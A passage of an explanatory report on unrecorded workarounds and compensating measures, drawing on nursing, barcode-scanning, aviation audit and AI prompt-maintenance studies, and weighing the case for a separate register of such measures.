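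In 93% of the problems, the nurse got what the patient needed and did nothing more. One night nurse who ran out of clean linen took several sets from another unit. Her patients had clean beds, but the other unit had less linen, and the people who stocked the linen did not learn of the shortage.

In the remaining 7%, Tucker and Edmondson included any attempt to draw attention to the problem, even if nothing came of it. In one case, an intensive care nurse had moved a sleeping child to the cancer ward on a specialised bed that had to go back. The ward's nurse returned the bed and telephoned the intensive care manager so that it wouldn't happen again, saying first that she didn't want to get anyone in trouble.

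Nurses lost an average of 33 minutes per eight-hour shift to failures the hospital could have eliminated. Incident reports would not include this time, because the patients still got their linen and medicines.

Tucker and Edmondson's sample isn't representative. They looked for hospitals with a reputation for excellent nursing, except for the first, a small community hospital that supplied about a third of the observation hours. They observed another hospital for only an hour and a half. Still, the pattern varied little between sites, and hospitals with a worse reputation are unlikely to report much more.

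### What a log of overrides leaves out

The nurse who ran out of linen may have had no obvious place to record the problem, but nurses who use barcode scanners have one. Before giving a drug, they scan the patient's wristband and the drug's label, and the computer warns them if either doesn't match the order. They can override the warning or skip a scan that won't work, but they have to enter a reason.

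In *Workarounds to Barcode Medication Administration Systems*, Koppel, Wetterneck and colleagues (2008) studied these systems at five American hospitals between 2003 and 2006. They watched and shadowed nurses, interviewed staff, sat in on meetings, took part in one hospital's analysis of possible failures, and read a month of override logs from four of the hospitals. They found 15 types of workaround and 31 probable causes. Some nurses kept spare copies of patients' barcodes on doorjambs, carts or their own belts so they could scan without going to the wristband. The probable causes included chewed wristbands, barcodes covered by labels reminding staff to scan them, dead batteries, and carts too big to fit into the room.

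Nurses overrode the system for 10.3% of about 308,000 recorded drug administrations. For 24,620 (77%) of the 31,772 overrides that the researchers could classify, nurses reported in effect that the barcode wouldn't scan, without specifying whether the label, the scanner or something else was at fault. A manager reading the log would know that scanning had failed thousands of times in a month but not what to repair.

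The log also contains only the workarounds the computer could detect. A nurse who scans the copy on the doorjamb leaves the same record as one who scans the wristband, and only an observer in the corridor saw the difference. Koppel and colleagues warn that their override figures don't measure how often workarounds happen.

van der Veen, Taxis and colleagues (2020), in *Factors associated with workarounds in barcode‐assisted medication administration in hospitals*, came closer to measuring that. Between 2014 and 2016, trained pharmacy students accompanied 272 nurses at four Dutch hospitals. The nurses knew that someone was observing them but not exactly what the students were recording. The students saw at least one workaround in 62.7% of 5,793 drug administrations, and the most common kind was a departure from procedure such as not scanning at all. The difference between 62.7% and 10.3% doesn't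 show how much an override log misses, because the hospitals, the decade and the definitions were all different. Some of the Dutch workarounds may also have been shortcuts with no fault behind them.

In the Dutch data, the odds of a workaround were also 5.6 times as high when there were six or more patients to each nurse as when there were five or fewer, with a plausible range of about 3 to 11 times. If half of all doses involved a workaround at the lower ratio, about 85% would at the higher one. Neither nurses' experience nor the share of drugs that came with a barcode made a significant difference.

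The scanners still seem to have been useful. Staff at the four American hospitals that supplied the logs apparently changed what they were doing after 23,828 mismatch alerts in one year, for instance by fetching a different drug.

### The nurses who made Sepsis Watch work

Sepsis is a treatable but life-threatening complication of infection that doctors often find hard to recognise early. Sepsis Watch, developed at Duke University and its health system in North Carolina, uses deep learning to estimate which emergency patients are likely to develop it. According to the Duke Institute for Health Innovation's *Sepsis Watch*, the project team worked out a procedure for using the tool with the hospital's rapid response nurses. From 5 November 2018, the nurses followed this procedure, looking at the tool's warnings and passing them on to the doctors.

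Doctors sometimes reacted with indifference or suspicion. Dina Sarro, one of the nurses, told a reporter that when a doctor asked why the AI was worried about a patient, she had no good answer, because the warning came from an algorithm (Machine Learning Times). The nurses worked around this by using what they knew of the doctors' schedules and by choosing their words carefully, because a nurse telling a doctor to look again at a patient goes against the usual hierarchy. Elish and Watkins, in *Repairing Innovation* (2020), call this "repair work" and conclude that the nurses did most of it, and that it was largely unseen and undervalued.

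The nurses were compensating for a tool that couldn't explain its warnings. The hospital had planned for them to relay the warnings to doctors, but not for the tact they used. A register entry reading "nurse reviews alerts and informs doctor" would leave out that tact. If the hospital later gave the job to staff who didn't know the doctors, the entry would still look correct while the tool became less effective.

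The study, which PS News (2023) describes as lasting two years, covers one tool at one hospital, and the researchers had close ties to the people who built it. Elish's earlier paper on the same collaboration (2018) drew on about 20 hours of interviews and 15 hours of observation. She also co-wrote *The Human Body is a Black Box* (Sendak, Futoma and colleagues, 2019) with members of the Duke team. These ties probably gave her access that an outsider wouldn't have had, but they may also have made her account more favorable to the tool.

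Fox and colleagues (2023) found a related kind of work among people who handle waste alongside automated equipment, and they call it "patchwork". Çögenli (2026) summarises it in *Matched Starts, Divergent Objects* as calibrating, troubleshooting and repairing that fills the gap between what a technology is promised to do and what it does. For example, if a sorting robot kept mistaking wet cardboard for plastic and a worker picked the cardboard out again, the plant's output would look like the robot's achievement. The concept helps an organisation recognise such work but not estimate how many hours it takes.

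### A script that stayed unofficial

The university's Copilot script, described earlier, is the only one of these cases in which the person who compensated for the AI system explains why the measure stayed outside official systems. Lee and colleagues base the account on that person's field notes, memories and emails.

The technical obstacle was easier to deal with than opposition within the organisation. On an earlier project, a manager whom colleagues considered an IT tools expert had suggested connecting the work to a centrally managed system. The script's writer saw this as a way to bury the project in bureaucracy and declined. Later, by this account, the manager publicly questioned the writer's job title, and a senior leader insisted that the project cost nothing and go through central approval. Progress once stopped for months until a senior academic intervened. The writer then took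 the project to academics in other faculties and a research centre.

Lee and colleagues call the result a shadow system, which copies official data and reshapes it outside the university's normal governance. They recommend that organisations set up channels that make such adaptations visible and legitimate, and reduce the political risk of admitting to them.

The published account gives only the script writer's side of the dispute, as what the writer "perceived". The manager might say that a script a whole faculty could come to depend on belonged on a central system, where it would at least have been recorded. But the case suggests that people may keep a workaround to themselves because declaring it can mean losing control of it, a motive that has little to do with blame or lack of time.

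### Measuring the correction of generative AI

In *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025) had 16 experienced developers complete 246 tasks in projects they knew well, and randomly chose the tasks on which they could use AI. Tasks took 19% longer when AI was allowed. The developers accepted fewer than 44% of the AI's suggestions, and screen recordings showed that they spent about 9% of their time reviewing and cleaning up its output.

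Afterwards the developers estimated that AI had made them 20% faster. The sample was small, the projects were large and mature, and the tools date from early 2025, so the slowdown may not hold for today's models. The mistaken estimate matters more here because it is a reason to distrust any figure that relies on workers' memory of how long they spent.

*AI-Generated Draft Replies Integrated Into Health Records and Physicians' Electronic Communication* (Tai-Seale et al., 2024) compared 122 physicians, some of whom received AI-written drafts of replies to patients' messages. It used times logged automatically by the record system instead of asking the physicians. Those with drafts spent 21.8% longer reading, and the time they spent replying didn't change significantly. Some of the extra reading must have been checking, but the logs don't show whether a doctor was correcting a wrong dose or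 just getting through a long draft.

Both methods are useful for a register because they measure effort without relying on anyone to report it. However, they don't show what the developers or physicians corrected, so they can't be used to identify which faults recur.

### What workers tell surveys

Surveys reach far more people than observers can, but the best-known ones come from companies with something to sell.

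| Survey | Who paid and what they sell | Sample | Main result | Did it report whether people recorded corrections? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BetterUp Labs with Stanford's Social Media Lab (September 2025) | BetterUp, coaching for employees | 1,150 US desk workers | 40% had received poor AI-made work from others in the past month; each instance took nearly two hours to deal with | No, but 34% of recipients told teammates or managers |
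| Workday (January 2026) | Workday, personnel and finance software with AI features | 3,200 employees and leaders | Nearly 40% of the time that AI saved went on correcting, rewriting and checking | No |
| Stack Overflow (July 2025) | Stack Overflow, a question site for programmers that also sells data to AI companies | About 49,000 developers | 66% were frustrated by answers that are "almost right"; 45% said that debugging AI code takes longer | No |

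Workday's figure means that a worker who saves five hours a week loses nearly two of them to rework. The company blamed generic AI tools, but it sells specialised ones and so has a commercial interest in that conclusion. The survey answers may still be accurate, and all three surveys found that correction is common. But each relies on workers' own estimates, and the 16 developers were wrong even about whether AI had saved them time.

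The BetterUp figure of 34% comes closest to measuring whether anyone reports a correction. It isn't comparable to the 7% of problems that nurses drew attention to, because it is the share of people who say they tell somebody, while the nursing figure is the share of problems in which an observer saw them do so. BetterUp also asked about sloppy work that a colleague had passed on, and complaining about a colleague is quite different from noting that the company's chatbot gets the same thing wrong every day. Telling a teammate creates no record in either case.

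### What a study of reported harm can see

For *The Quiet Path from Seemingly Minor Design Errors to Workplace AI Incidents*, De Miguel Velázquez, Šćepanović and colleagues (2026) took all 1,256 incidents in the AI Incident Database up to November 2025 and used a language model to pick out those that happened at work, which gave 286. They matched 214 of these to tasks they had asked workers about, such as gathering legal research, and compared how the AI had behaved with how workers wanted it to behave. The model classified a mismatch as contributing to the incident in 179 of the 214 cases. The most common mismatch was that the AI was basic where workers wanted precision.

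A collection of incidents like this one is good at showing how compensation fails. Lawyers wanted a practical research tool and got one that invented cases, and the incidents are the times when nobody caught the invented cases before they reached a court. The collection also covers 12 sectors and more than a decade, which no field observer could do, so it can reveal trends such as the rise after 2022 in incidents involving overly imaginative AI.

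A database built on press reports won't include the lawyer who finds an invented case in time and deletes it. Tucker and Edmondson observed 194 failures in 239 hours with 26 nurses, while the database yielded 286 workplace incidents for the whole period from 2013. The ratio means little, because a missing bag of linen is much less serious than an incident in the news, but it gives some idea of how few everyday failures could appear in the database.

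De Miguel Velázquez and colleagues also mention an earlier study of clinicians who struggled to summarise their notes with a language model because it was too rigid for open-ended, messy notes. If those clinicians had quietly rewritten every summary, the database would have had nothing to list.

The 179 incidents alone also can't show whether mismatched systems are more dangerous. That would require knowing how many mismatched systems are in use without incident because their users cope. If 84% of all workplace AI is mismatched in this sense, the finding would not be evidence that mismatch raises risk.

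The incidents may also be skewed towards systems that leave people no room to compensate. In one of them, staff couldn't override the decisions of an AI that directed field technicians, and engineers complained that they couldn't turn it off even when the case needed a human. An equally faulty system that staff could overrule might never have made the news.

The researchers acknowledge that their data mostly cover newsworthy and US-focused harms and may miss workers' everyday experience. For example, overly polite AI accounted for almost none of the incidents, but they caution against taking comfort from this because the harm from a flattering system may take a long time to surface.

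### Why people leave compensations unreported

Lack of time is a well-supported explanation for why workarounds go unreported. Nurses' staffing left them barely able to keep up with their required work, so a quick fix was often all they could manage. They were willing to give extra time, but they gave it to patients first. Nine of the ten nurses whom Tucker and Edmondson followed for a whole shift stayed late without pay, by 45 minutes on average. The Dutch study is weaker support because it shows that busy nurses work around the system more often, but it didn't examine whether they report doing so less.

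People who take pride in coping with a problem may feel that there is nothing left to report once they have solved it. In interviews, seven of nine nurses said they felt gratified when they got past an obstacle, and one described working around problems as simply part of her job. Nine interviews can't show how common this feeling is, but the team at Morrison's engine plant was also proud enough of its results to drop its request for more staff.

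Fear of blame appears mostly as concern for reputation. About 70% of the nurses interviewed thought their manager expected them to deal with daily disruptions alone, and asking for help could look like incompetence. Nurses took 42% of problems to someone they were close to rather than to the person best placed to fix the cause. The review *Nurses’ workarounds in acute healthcare settings* mentions a study in which nurses avoided reporting errors by redefining what counted as an error. But Koppel and colleagues describe the barcode workarounds as neither rare nor secret. Hospital committees discussed them routinely and suppliers knew about many of them, so fear can't explain a failure to report them.

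Of the reasons people don't report workarounds, the lack of a form is the one a register would most obviously remove, but the evidence on it is mixed. Tucker told the Harvard Gazette (2002) that hospitals had no organisational mechanism for learning from these individual failures. But the barcode system required a reason for every override, and users entered "won't scan" in three cases out of four. Buncefield had an electronic defect log, but supervisors didn't use it for the sticking gauge. None of these studies tested the remedy directly by introducing a form and counting what people wrote in it.

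Two other reasons for not reporting have at least as much evidence behind them. The first is that reporting achieves nothing. A nurse told Tucker and Edmondson that colleagues on her floor used to suggest changes, but "no one seems to listen and now no one bothers trying". Managers who were present on the ward were more likely to hear about problems, which also suggests that people report when someone is there to respond. The second reason is that people stop recognising workarounds as workarounds. Koppel and colleagues suspect that some had become accepted as best practice in the hospitals they studied. If so, their own observers would have missed them too.

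Nearly all of this evidence comes from nurses, and most of it dates from before 2010. For people who correct AI, the only evidence on motives is one insider's account of a single script. Surveys of these people measured the hours they spent on corrections, but not why the corrections went unrecorded.

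## Finding compensations nobody has recorded

An organisation can find unreported workarounds by watching staff do ordinary work, reading the traces that work leaves in logs and files, or removing a measure and seeing what changes. EPRI advises surveying the plant and asking operators about workarounds, which is a simple version of watching. This approach misses whatever the operators no longer notice.

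### Riding along on routine flights

Airlines have a much more thorough method, the line operations safety audit (LOSA), in which trained observers sit in the spare cockpit seat on scheduled flights and write down what makes each flight harder, what the pilots get wrong and how they deal with both. Researchers at the University of Texas began the work in 1994 for Delta Air Lines, which wanted to know whether its pilots used the teamwork training it had given them. The National Academies' *Emerging Hazards in Commercial Aviation* (2024) describes broad use of such audits to find early signs of trouble.

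The FAA's *Line Operations Safety Audits* (2006) describes how airlines can run a voluntary audit. A committee from management, the training and safety departments and the pilots' union decides what to look at. The airline writes to all its pilots at least a month ahead. Observers, mostly pilots from the same airline, ride on at least 50 flights for each fleet, with as many different crews as possible. They speak up only if the flight is in serious and immediate danger.

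*Line Operation Safety Audits (LOSA)* (Klinect, Murray and colleagues, 2003) describes audits in which observers train for about five days. Each observer covers no more than 15 flights, because writing up one flight can take three or four hours. A few people from different parts of the airline then check the data and remove mistakes, such as an "error" against a procedure that doesn't exist. The airline chooses what to improve, tells the pilots, and repeats the audit about three years later to see whether anything has changed.

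Most of the other rules exist to stop pilots from flying by the book for the observer's benefit, which the FAA calls "angel" performance. Observers don't record names, dates or flight numbers. A crew can refuse an observer without giving a reason, and if many do, the airline should suspend the audit. Management and the union agree in writing that nobody will use the data to discipline pilots. Klinect and colleagues, who run audits for airlines, knew of no pilot disciplined over anything observers saw on more than 2,200 flights.

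### What the observers saw

By 2013 the archive held more than 20,000 observations from over 70 airlines. *Intentionally Noncompliant* (Werfelman, 2013) reports that observers saw at least one deliberate departure from procedure on 49% of flights, such as running through a checklist from memory. On about 35% of flights, the aircraft deviated in some way, such as flying at the wrong speed or height. Crews handled sudden malfunctions badly 16% of the time, often before departure, when they took shortcuts such as pulling a circuit breaker. If the flight then landed normally, there would usually have been no incident to report.

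Flights with no deliberate deviations from procedure averaged 2.1 unintentional errors, and flights with two or more averaged 7.5. All the flights had about the same number of external difficulties, so harder conditions probably don't explain the gap. But a careless crew would deviate more often and also make more unintentional errors, so the figures don't prove that skipping a procedure causes other errors.

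Observers also see pilots make up for faults in their equipment. A working group of regulators and industry, whose report the FAA published, drew on observations from 9,155 flights. Only one flight in ten followed the plan the crew had originally entered in the flight computer. Some holding patterns (the loops aircraft fly while waiting) are wrong in these computers' databases, so pilots have to check them, sometimes against a different chart from the one they are using. The group wrote that people rarely note such preventive work explicitly.

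*The Important Data You Dont See* (2024), from the pilots' union ALPA, cites observations suggesting that pilots step in to manage a malfunction on 20% of normal flights. It also reports about 629,000 successful jet flights for every accident from 2007 to 2016. If both figures are right, crews managed a malfunction on roughly 126,000 flights for each accident. The union has an interest in showing how much pilots do, and many of those malfunctions were probably minor.

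The best evidence that an audit leads to improvement comes from Continental Airlines. After its 1996 audit, the airline trained every pilot in managing errors, and a second audit in 2000 found 70% fewer approaches that broke its rules for a stable descent. The figure comes from the airline's own training manager, and there was no comparison airline.

### What an audit misses

An audit of 50 flights is enough to find common workarounds but not rare ones. If a workaround occurs on one flight in 20, the chance of seeing it at least once is 92%. If it occurs on one flight in 200, the chance is about 22%. At Buncefield, where the gauge stuck 14 times in about 100 days, an observer who spent one day in the control room would have had at most a one-in-seven chance of seeing it stick.

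Observers can't see intentions, so they infer them from what pilots say or from how often a crew misses the same step, a method Klinect admitted was imperfect. They may also overlook practices they share with the crews, so the FAA suggests that 10–20% of observers come from outside the airline. It also advises airlines to wait at least a year after a major accident before observing flights, because pilots will be too sensitive to observation to behave normally.

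Even a good audit may lead to nothing. Klinect told Werfelman's audience that many airlines give the results to staff who are already overloaded with the latest crisis, and that data about future trouble lack urgency. Morrison's engine plant had the same difficulty when it requested more staff.

### Watching people who work with AI

Airlines have extended the method beyond the cockpit to air traffic control, dispatch, cabin service, maintenance and ramp work, with colleagues observing one another, according to the FAA's *General Questions*. In the studies described earlier, the closest equivalents for software are the pharmacy students who followed Dutch nurses and the screen recordings of developers using AI. Both were one-off research projects, so they didn't lead to regular audits.

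In the invented hospital, a triage nurse from another site could sit beside a colleague for a shift. For each message, she would note what the chatbot did, what her colleague did with the result, whether that followed the written procedure, and whether it left a record. She would pay particular attention to work outside the software. Her colleague might telephone a patient instead of correcting the message on screen, keep a paper list of words the chatbot misreads, or ask it every question twice and compare the answers. At Buncefield, an alarm clock in the control room was a similar sign of a workaround.

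The same protections would matter, perhaps more than in aviation, because staff may fear that the audit is meant to find out whether the software can replace them. A hospital could promise not to use the observations to set staffing levels, but staff who doubt the promise will hide their workarounds or exaggerate them.

### Logs, edits and tickets

Watching people work is expensive, and it doesn't help much when an AI system runs overnight with nobody beside it. Logs and files are cheaper and cover every case, but they capture only the parts of the work that pass through a computer, as the hospitals' barcode override logs showed.

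If the organisation keeps both the AI's draft and the version a person sent, it can compare the two. Suppose the chatbot drafts 400 replies about fasting and nurses delete the same sentence from 300 of them. The nurses are almost certainly compensating for a fault in that sentence. Someone still has to read a sample of the edits, since many are a matter of taste. If a nurse ignores the draft and writes her own reply, there is no edit to find.

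Recurring complaints can help too. A programmer can often find an ordinary bug from a single report, because the program records where it failed. An AI model leaves no such record, and one wrong answer may be chance, so developers need many similar reports. *Discovering and Validating AI Errors With Crowdsourced Failure Reports* (Cabrera, Druck and colleagues, 2021) describes a tool that groups similar reports and lets a developer test a hunch, for example that a glasses detector fails on a certain kind of photograph. Ten AI practitioners used it to find consistent failures, and retraining with examples of these failures improved the model.

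Complaint records help only if users can see the output and judge it. Patients can't see that the chatbot has wrongly filed their message as routine, so they won't complain about it. A nurse who catches the error may not complain either, because the message has reached the right place.

Records of what an AI agent did can reveal a change that its maker's own tests missed. In spring 2026, users complained for about six weeks that Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, had got worse. InfoQ's *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints to Three Overlapping* (2026) describes Stella Laurenzo's independent audit of 6,852 session files and 234,760 tool calls, the actions the agent took. She found that the agent had shifted from researching a problem first to editing code first. Anthropic's account doesn't confirm everything in her audit, but the symptoms fit the causes the company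 found.

One user wrote a script that ran before the agent changed a file and countered five of the agent's unwanted behaviors, which the user blamed on the system prompt and the model's training. InfoQ takes the user's improved results as support for Anthropic's diagnosis, although they rest on one person's account. The script is a compensating measure on a customer's computer, and it became known only because the user posted it online.

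### The history of a prompt

Many software teams keep prompts in a repository that stores every version of each file, with a commit message from whoever changed it. Anyone with access can compare versions and look for lines added soon after an incident. In the invented hospital, the line about fasting times would date from the days after the patient's operation was postponed, a strong hint about its purpose even if the developer had left no explanation.

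Tafreshipour, Almeida and colleagues (2024), in *Prompting in the Wild*, examined 1,262 prompt changes in 243 open-source projects. Only 204 of the 931 commit messages (21.9%) mentioned the prompt change. Of those, 142 were no more specific than "Update prompts". The other 62, about one in 15 of all the commit messages, gave some detail on what the developer had changed or why. Only two of the 62 were about stopping the model from making things up, and three were about adapting to a different model or other technology.

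The prompts also mostly grew. Additions made up 30.1% of the changes and removals 8.8%. Lines that tell a model what to do or avoid while it works, where a patch would usually go, were added nearly four times as often as they were removed. Old patches probably stay in place, but the study doesn't show how many of the added lines were patches. Most changes came with new features, and some additions must have been ordinary instructions for those features.

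Tafreshipour and colleagues confirmed 15 cases in which a change introduced a contradiction into a prompt. One prompt contained an instruction not to make chapters short and a later instruction to keep them short. They also tried to check whether the changes worked, but only seven of 101 projects had usable tests or example inputs. In four of the seven, the model's answers changed as the developer had intended, in two they didn't change, and in one they changed in some other way.

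The study covers Python projects up to August 2024, and practice may have improved since. The researchers looked for explanations only in commit messages, so they would have missed any in discussion pages or emails. Still, a team reconstructing its register from prompt histories will probably find the date and wording of most patches but the reason for few of them. Code comments in which developers admit to a shortcut can supply some of the missing reasons.

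Instruction files for coding agents are another place to look. Developers put a file such as AGENTS.md or CLAUDE.md in a project to tell the agent how to work there, and more than 60,000 public projects have one. An entry such as "never edit the generated files by hand" could be a sensible convention or a workaround for something an older model kept doing, and readers usually can't tell which from the text alone.

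### Taking one line away

A removal test, which machine learning researchers call an ablation, can show what a line does even when nobody knows why it is there. An engineer runs the same tasks with and without the line and compares the results. This is unusually easy for a prompt, because every line is in the file and the engineer can delete them one at a time.

Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, published in April 2026, describes such a test. Claude Opus 4.7 tended to write much more than the previous model. To compensate, Anthropic added a line to Claude Code's system prompt that limited the text between tool calls to 25 words and final answers to 100 words unless the task needed more. Several weeks of internal testing showed no loss of quality, and Anthropic released the line with the model on 16 April.

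While investigating the complaints, engineers removed lines from the prompt one by one and ran a broader set of evaluations. One evaluation showed that the length limit reduced performance by 3% for both Opus 4.7 and the older Opus 4.6. Anthropic had known why the line was there but not that it reduced performance, and removed it on 20 April.

A drop of 3% is hard to detect. If a model solves about 70 of 100 test tasks, chance alone moves the score by four or five tasks in either direction. Reliably detecting a fall from 70% to 67% would take about 3,700 tasks per version, or fewer if both versions attempt the same tasks. Anthropic doesn't name the evaluation or give its size, so outsiders can't judge how certain the 3% is. Withdrawing the line was still reasonable, because if the drop wasn't real, the only harm was some longer answers.

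The choice of test tasks matters as much as their number. If an engineer removes the hospital's dose filter and tests the chatbot on 5,000 questions about appointments, the filter will seem to do nothing. Tests of a measure against a rare fault have to include cases that can trigger the fault, and someone who doesn't know what the measure is for may not think to include them.

### Do instruction files help?

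In *Evaluating AGENTS.md*, Gloaguen, Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues (2026) ran removal tests on whole instruction files. They gave four coding agents 138 tasks from 12 projects whose developers had written such a file. Each agent tried each task with the developers' file, with a file it had generated itself, and with no file. The researchers also compared generated files with no file on another 300 tasks, from well-known projects that had no such files.

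| Comparison with no file | Change in tasks solved | Could chance explain it? | Change in cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generated file, 300 tasks | 0.5% lower | Yes (p = 0.87) | 20% higher |
| Generated file, 138 tasks | 2% lower | Yes (p = 0.37) | 23% higher |
| Developers' file, 138 tasks | 2.4% higher | Yes (p = 0.21) | Up to 19% higher |

The p-value is the probability of a difference at least this large if the file had no effect. Developers' files did significantly better than generated ones. The agents mostly followed the instructions. For example, they used a tool called uv 1.6 times per task when the file mentioned it and almost never otherwise. So the files changed how the agents worked and made the work more expensive, without clearly improving the result.

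This doesn't mean that a team can delete its file. The researchers measured whether the finished code passed its tests, and they say that security and efficiency need separate study. A line that keeps an agent away from a production database would not have improved the results in this experiment. An average over a whole file can also hide one line that helps and another that does harm. The agents ran on models from 2025 and tried each task once, and all the projects were in Python, which models know well.

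Another study, *Do Context Files Help Coding Agents?* (2026), controls more carefully how the instructions reach the agent. In one condition the agent gets the full file, and in another it gets a hint about where to look for information. The study deletes the original file from the project in every condition so that the agent can't find it by another route. It cites earlier work that found efficiency gains for Codex-family agents but did not control for this. Other removal tests need the same precaution. If the hospital deletes the fasting line from the prompt but the instruction is also in a document that the chatbot searches, the test will show no difference.

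Developers apply the same method to safeguards when they publish evaluations of a model with and without its filters. The difference shows how much the filters stop on those tests, and the result without filters shows what would get through if the filters failed. If a company publishes only the result with filters, readers cannot tell how much the filters are stopping. The two hospitals' incident counts had the same limitation.

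### Staging and rollback

Removing a measure from a live system can hurt people if the fault is still there. The hospital can first test the chatbot without the measure on stored messages, which puts no patient at risk. It can then run a copy without the measure alongside the real chatbot and compare the two, while patients see only the protected chatbot's replies. Next it can remove the measure for a small share of patients and wait long enough for rare problems to appear before going further. Anthropic now plans similar steps for changes that might make Claude Code less capable, with a waiting period, more evaluations and gradual release.

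A human check has to be tested differently, because no hospital should stop reading messages about chest pain to find out what happens. The nurse can keep reading every message while the software records what she would have missed by reading only those it marked urgent. This measures how many faults she catches without exposing anyone to them.

Before the test begins, hospital staff should also save the old version, decide what result would make them restore it, and name someone who can do so at night. Anthropic took four days to withdraw the length limit, and it had also needed a rollback for the 2025 sampling fault.

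### Testing measures together

Measures can also hide one another. Suppose the hospital already has a filter that blocks any chatbot reply containing a dose, and it adds a line to the prompt that forbids the chatbot to state doses. Engineers then ask the chatbot 1,000 test questions about medicines for children and count the wrong doses that get through.

| | Filter on | Filter off |
|---|---|---|
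| Prompt line in place | 0 | 10 |
| Prompt line removed | 4 | 200 |

Removing the line lets four wrong doses through, and removing the filter lets ten through. Removing both lets 200 through, though an engineer who tested each alone might expect 14. The danger is greater if two teams each test their own measure, conclude that it does little, and remove it in the same month.

An unrecognised compensation also made one of the Claude Code bugs hard to find. From 26 March, a fault caused the agent to discard its earlier reasoning at every step in sessions that had been idle for more than an hour, so it seemed forgetful. Anthropic had separately changed how Claude Code displays the model's reasoning, which happened to suppress the bug in most command-line sessions. Engineers therefore didn't see the fault even when they tested the version customers used, and they needed more than a week to find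 the cause. Anthropic also says that the length limit caused harm in combination with other prompt changes, so testing the limit in a different prompt might not have revealed the problem.

Four measures have 16 possible combinations of on and off, but a prompt with 30 lines has more than a billion, which is too many to test. Even the pairs number 435. It is more practical to test together the measures that deal with the same fault, which is easy if a register lists the underlying condition for each. Without a register, an engineer can remove all the lines and run stored messages to see how many faults they prevent in total, then restore the lines in groups until the faults disappear.

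## Arguments for and against a separate register

Staff who want to test measures in groups need a list of them, but they could keep that list inside the incident database. Where to keep it is fairly easy to settle, though it is harder to answer the objection that any such list adds paperwork without making anyone safer.

### Why keep a separate list

An incident record misses workarounds that have not yet caused an incident. EPRI, which wants every plant to keep a log of workarounds, describes a plant where operators closed some leaking valves during a shutdown. The valves supplied cooling water to the boiler doors. Nobody reopened them before the next startup, so the doors failed and the plant had to shut down again. There was no incident to report until that startup, but a register entry could have given the closed valves an owner and made reopening them before startup the condition for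 closing the entry.

Counting measures as incidents would also distort the incident record. In the invented hospital, the nurses caught 950 misfiled messages in January and missed 50. If every catch counted as an incident, there would be 1,000 reports, and an investigator would have to search them for the 50 errors the nurses missed. The total would show that the chatbot's faults doubled in February, but a monthly count in a single register entry would show the same rise without 2,000 reports. Logging each measure as a single incident would be no better, because a hospital that added four safeguards in a month would seem to have had four more incidents than a hospital that ignored its faults.

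Incident reports close within days or weeks, but a measure can stay in force for years. If one record covers both, the hospital must either keep old incidents open or lose track of its measures.

### Why keep everything in one system

Few organisations argue outright for a single system, but some rules lean towards one. The FDA accepts an adverse event report in place of a correction report, and the OECD's framework covers hazards and incidents together.

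The best argument against a separate register is that splitting the records can lose the link between a measure and the failure it hides. At the Buncefield fuel depot, nobody looked at the faults in the gauge and the switch together. With separate records, the link depends on staff entering the right reference number every time. If they do so nine times in ten, they can trace an incident to the measure and then to the repair only 81% of the time.

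A single reporting threshold is also simpler. A nurse who finds a misfiled message may not know whether it is an incident, a near miss, a hazard or a sign that her own checking is a compensating measure. If she has to choose between four forms, she may well not report it.

These arguments support having one place to report and one database, which can still hold two types of record. EPRI reprints a company procedure that takes roughly this approach. Operators file a workaround in the ordinary maintenance software with "OWA" at the start of the title, and supervisors keep a log of the entries with that label. A hospital could likewise give its staff one form and have a trained person sort the reports. This settles most of the dispute, as long as staff can enter a measure without an incident and the entry stays open when a linked incident closes.

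### Safety clutter

A register may also take up time without making work safer, which safety researchers call "safety clutter". In *Safety work versus the safety of work*, Rae and Provan (2019) distinguish activities done mainly to manage safety ("safety work") from the prevention of injury ("the safety of work"). They argue that safety work is primarily a performance and that preventing injury is only part of its purpose.

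In *Safety clutter and what to do about it*, a talk for an Australian regulator, Provan (2020) described a mine where workers filled in a risk assessment card before each job. Managers told him the cards were working because people filled them in. He and the staff went through a month's worth, about 8,000 cards, and found two that identified a hazard. The same worker had written both, on consecutive days, about a broken machine. On the third day the machine was still broken and the job had to be done, so he did it, and from then on ticked the boxes like everyone else.

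The two useful cards are a stronger argument against a register than the other 7,998. The worker recorded an underlying condition twice, as supporters of registers want, but nobody repaired the machine. A register would fail in the same way if its owner had no power to schedule repairs.

Other studies found similar frustration. *Safety clutter*, by Raheemy, Hallowell and colleagues, draws on focus groups with 29 construction safety professionals and about 200 hours spent with crews on 11 building sites. One electrician complained of doing "a lot of paper rather than focusing on my actual work". *Decluttering Safety* (2025), by Lim, Lingard and colleagues, draws on interviews with 18 people from the Australian construction industry. An employers' representative said that nobody read safety documents of 60 to 90 pages, so companies had added a short card for workers to fill in as well, which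 is a compensating measure for a document that doesn't work. Half of the interviewees came from contractors, who would save money with less paperwork, but the union and regulator representatives also complained about it. In a survey summarised in PSNet's *Identifying safety practices perceived as low value* (2023), healthcare staff in the UK and Australia often named paperwork and duplication as low-value safety practices.

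The research on safety clutter doesn't show that a separate register would be clutter. Raheemy and colleagues define clutter as waste in how people carry out a safety activity, and say that using forms doesn't automatically make an activity cluttered. They separate "conditional" clutter, which a better design could make useful, from "pure" clutter, which is wrong or obsolete. A register that nobody reads would be conditional clutter. Raheemy and colleagues also say that a direct causal link between clutter and serious injuries needs more evidence, and Lim and colleagues say that nobody has tested what happens when companies remove supposed clutter. Provan, who founded a safety consultancy, claimed that some organisations become less safe the more they invest in safety, but his examples don't measure this.

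One of his examples even supports a register. A company had drivers fill in a form with their route and planned breaks because managers didn't know where they were. It later fitted the vehicles with trackers that an operations centre monitored around the clock, but the drivers still had to fill in the form. Provan explains that people have opportunities to add safety tasks every day but very few to remove them. An expiry date creates an opportunity to remove them.

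The register has to stay short to work. Provan described companies that extended permits from high-risk jobs to every job. Workers then filled in five or ten times as many permits and no longer thought about the dangerous jobs any differently from the rest. A register that included every small adjustment would have the same problem. Reviewing even 40 entries a week, at three minutes each, would take the register's owner two hours.

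### Measures that go into hiding

Provan warned that the more managers push people to comply, the less the managers hear about what is going on. The hospital's managers might, for example, require the web team to register every patch to the chatbot's prompt, with a justification and two signatures. A developer in a hurry could then put the instruction in a document that the chatbot searches, where the rule doesn't apply. The register would look complete, but the patch would be harder to find. Alter's theory of workarounds predicts this kind of evasion, and the university employee who kept a Copilot script out of central IT did something similar.

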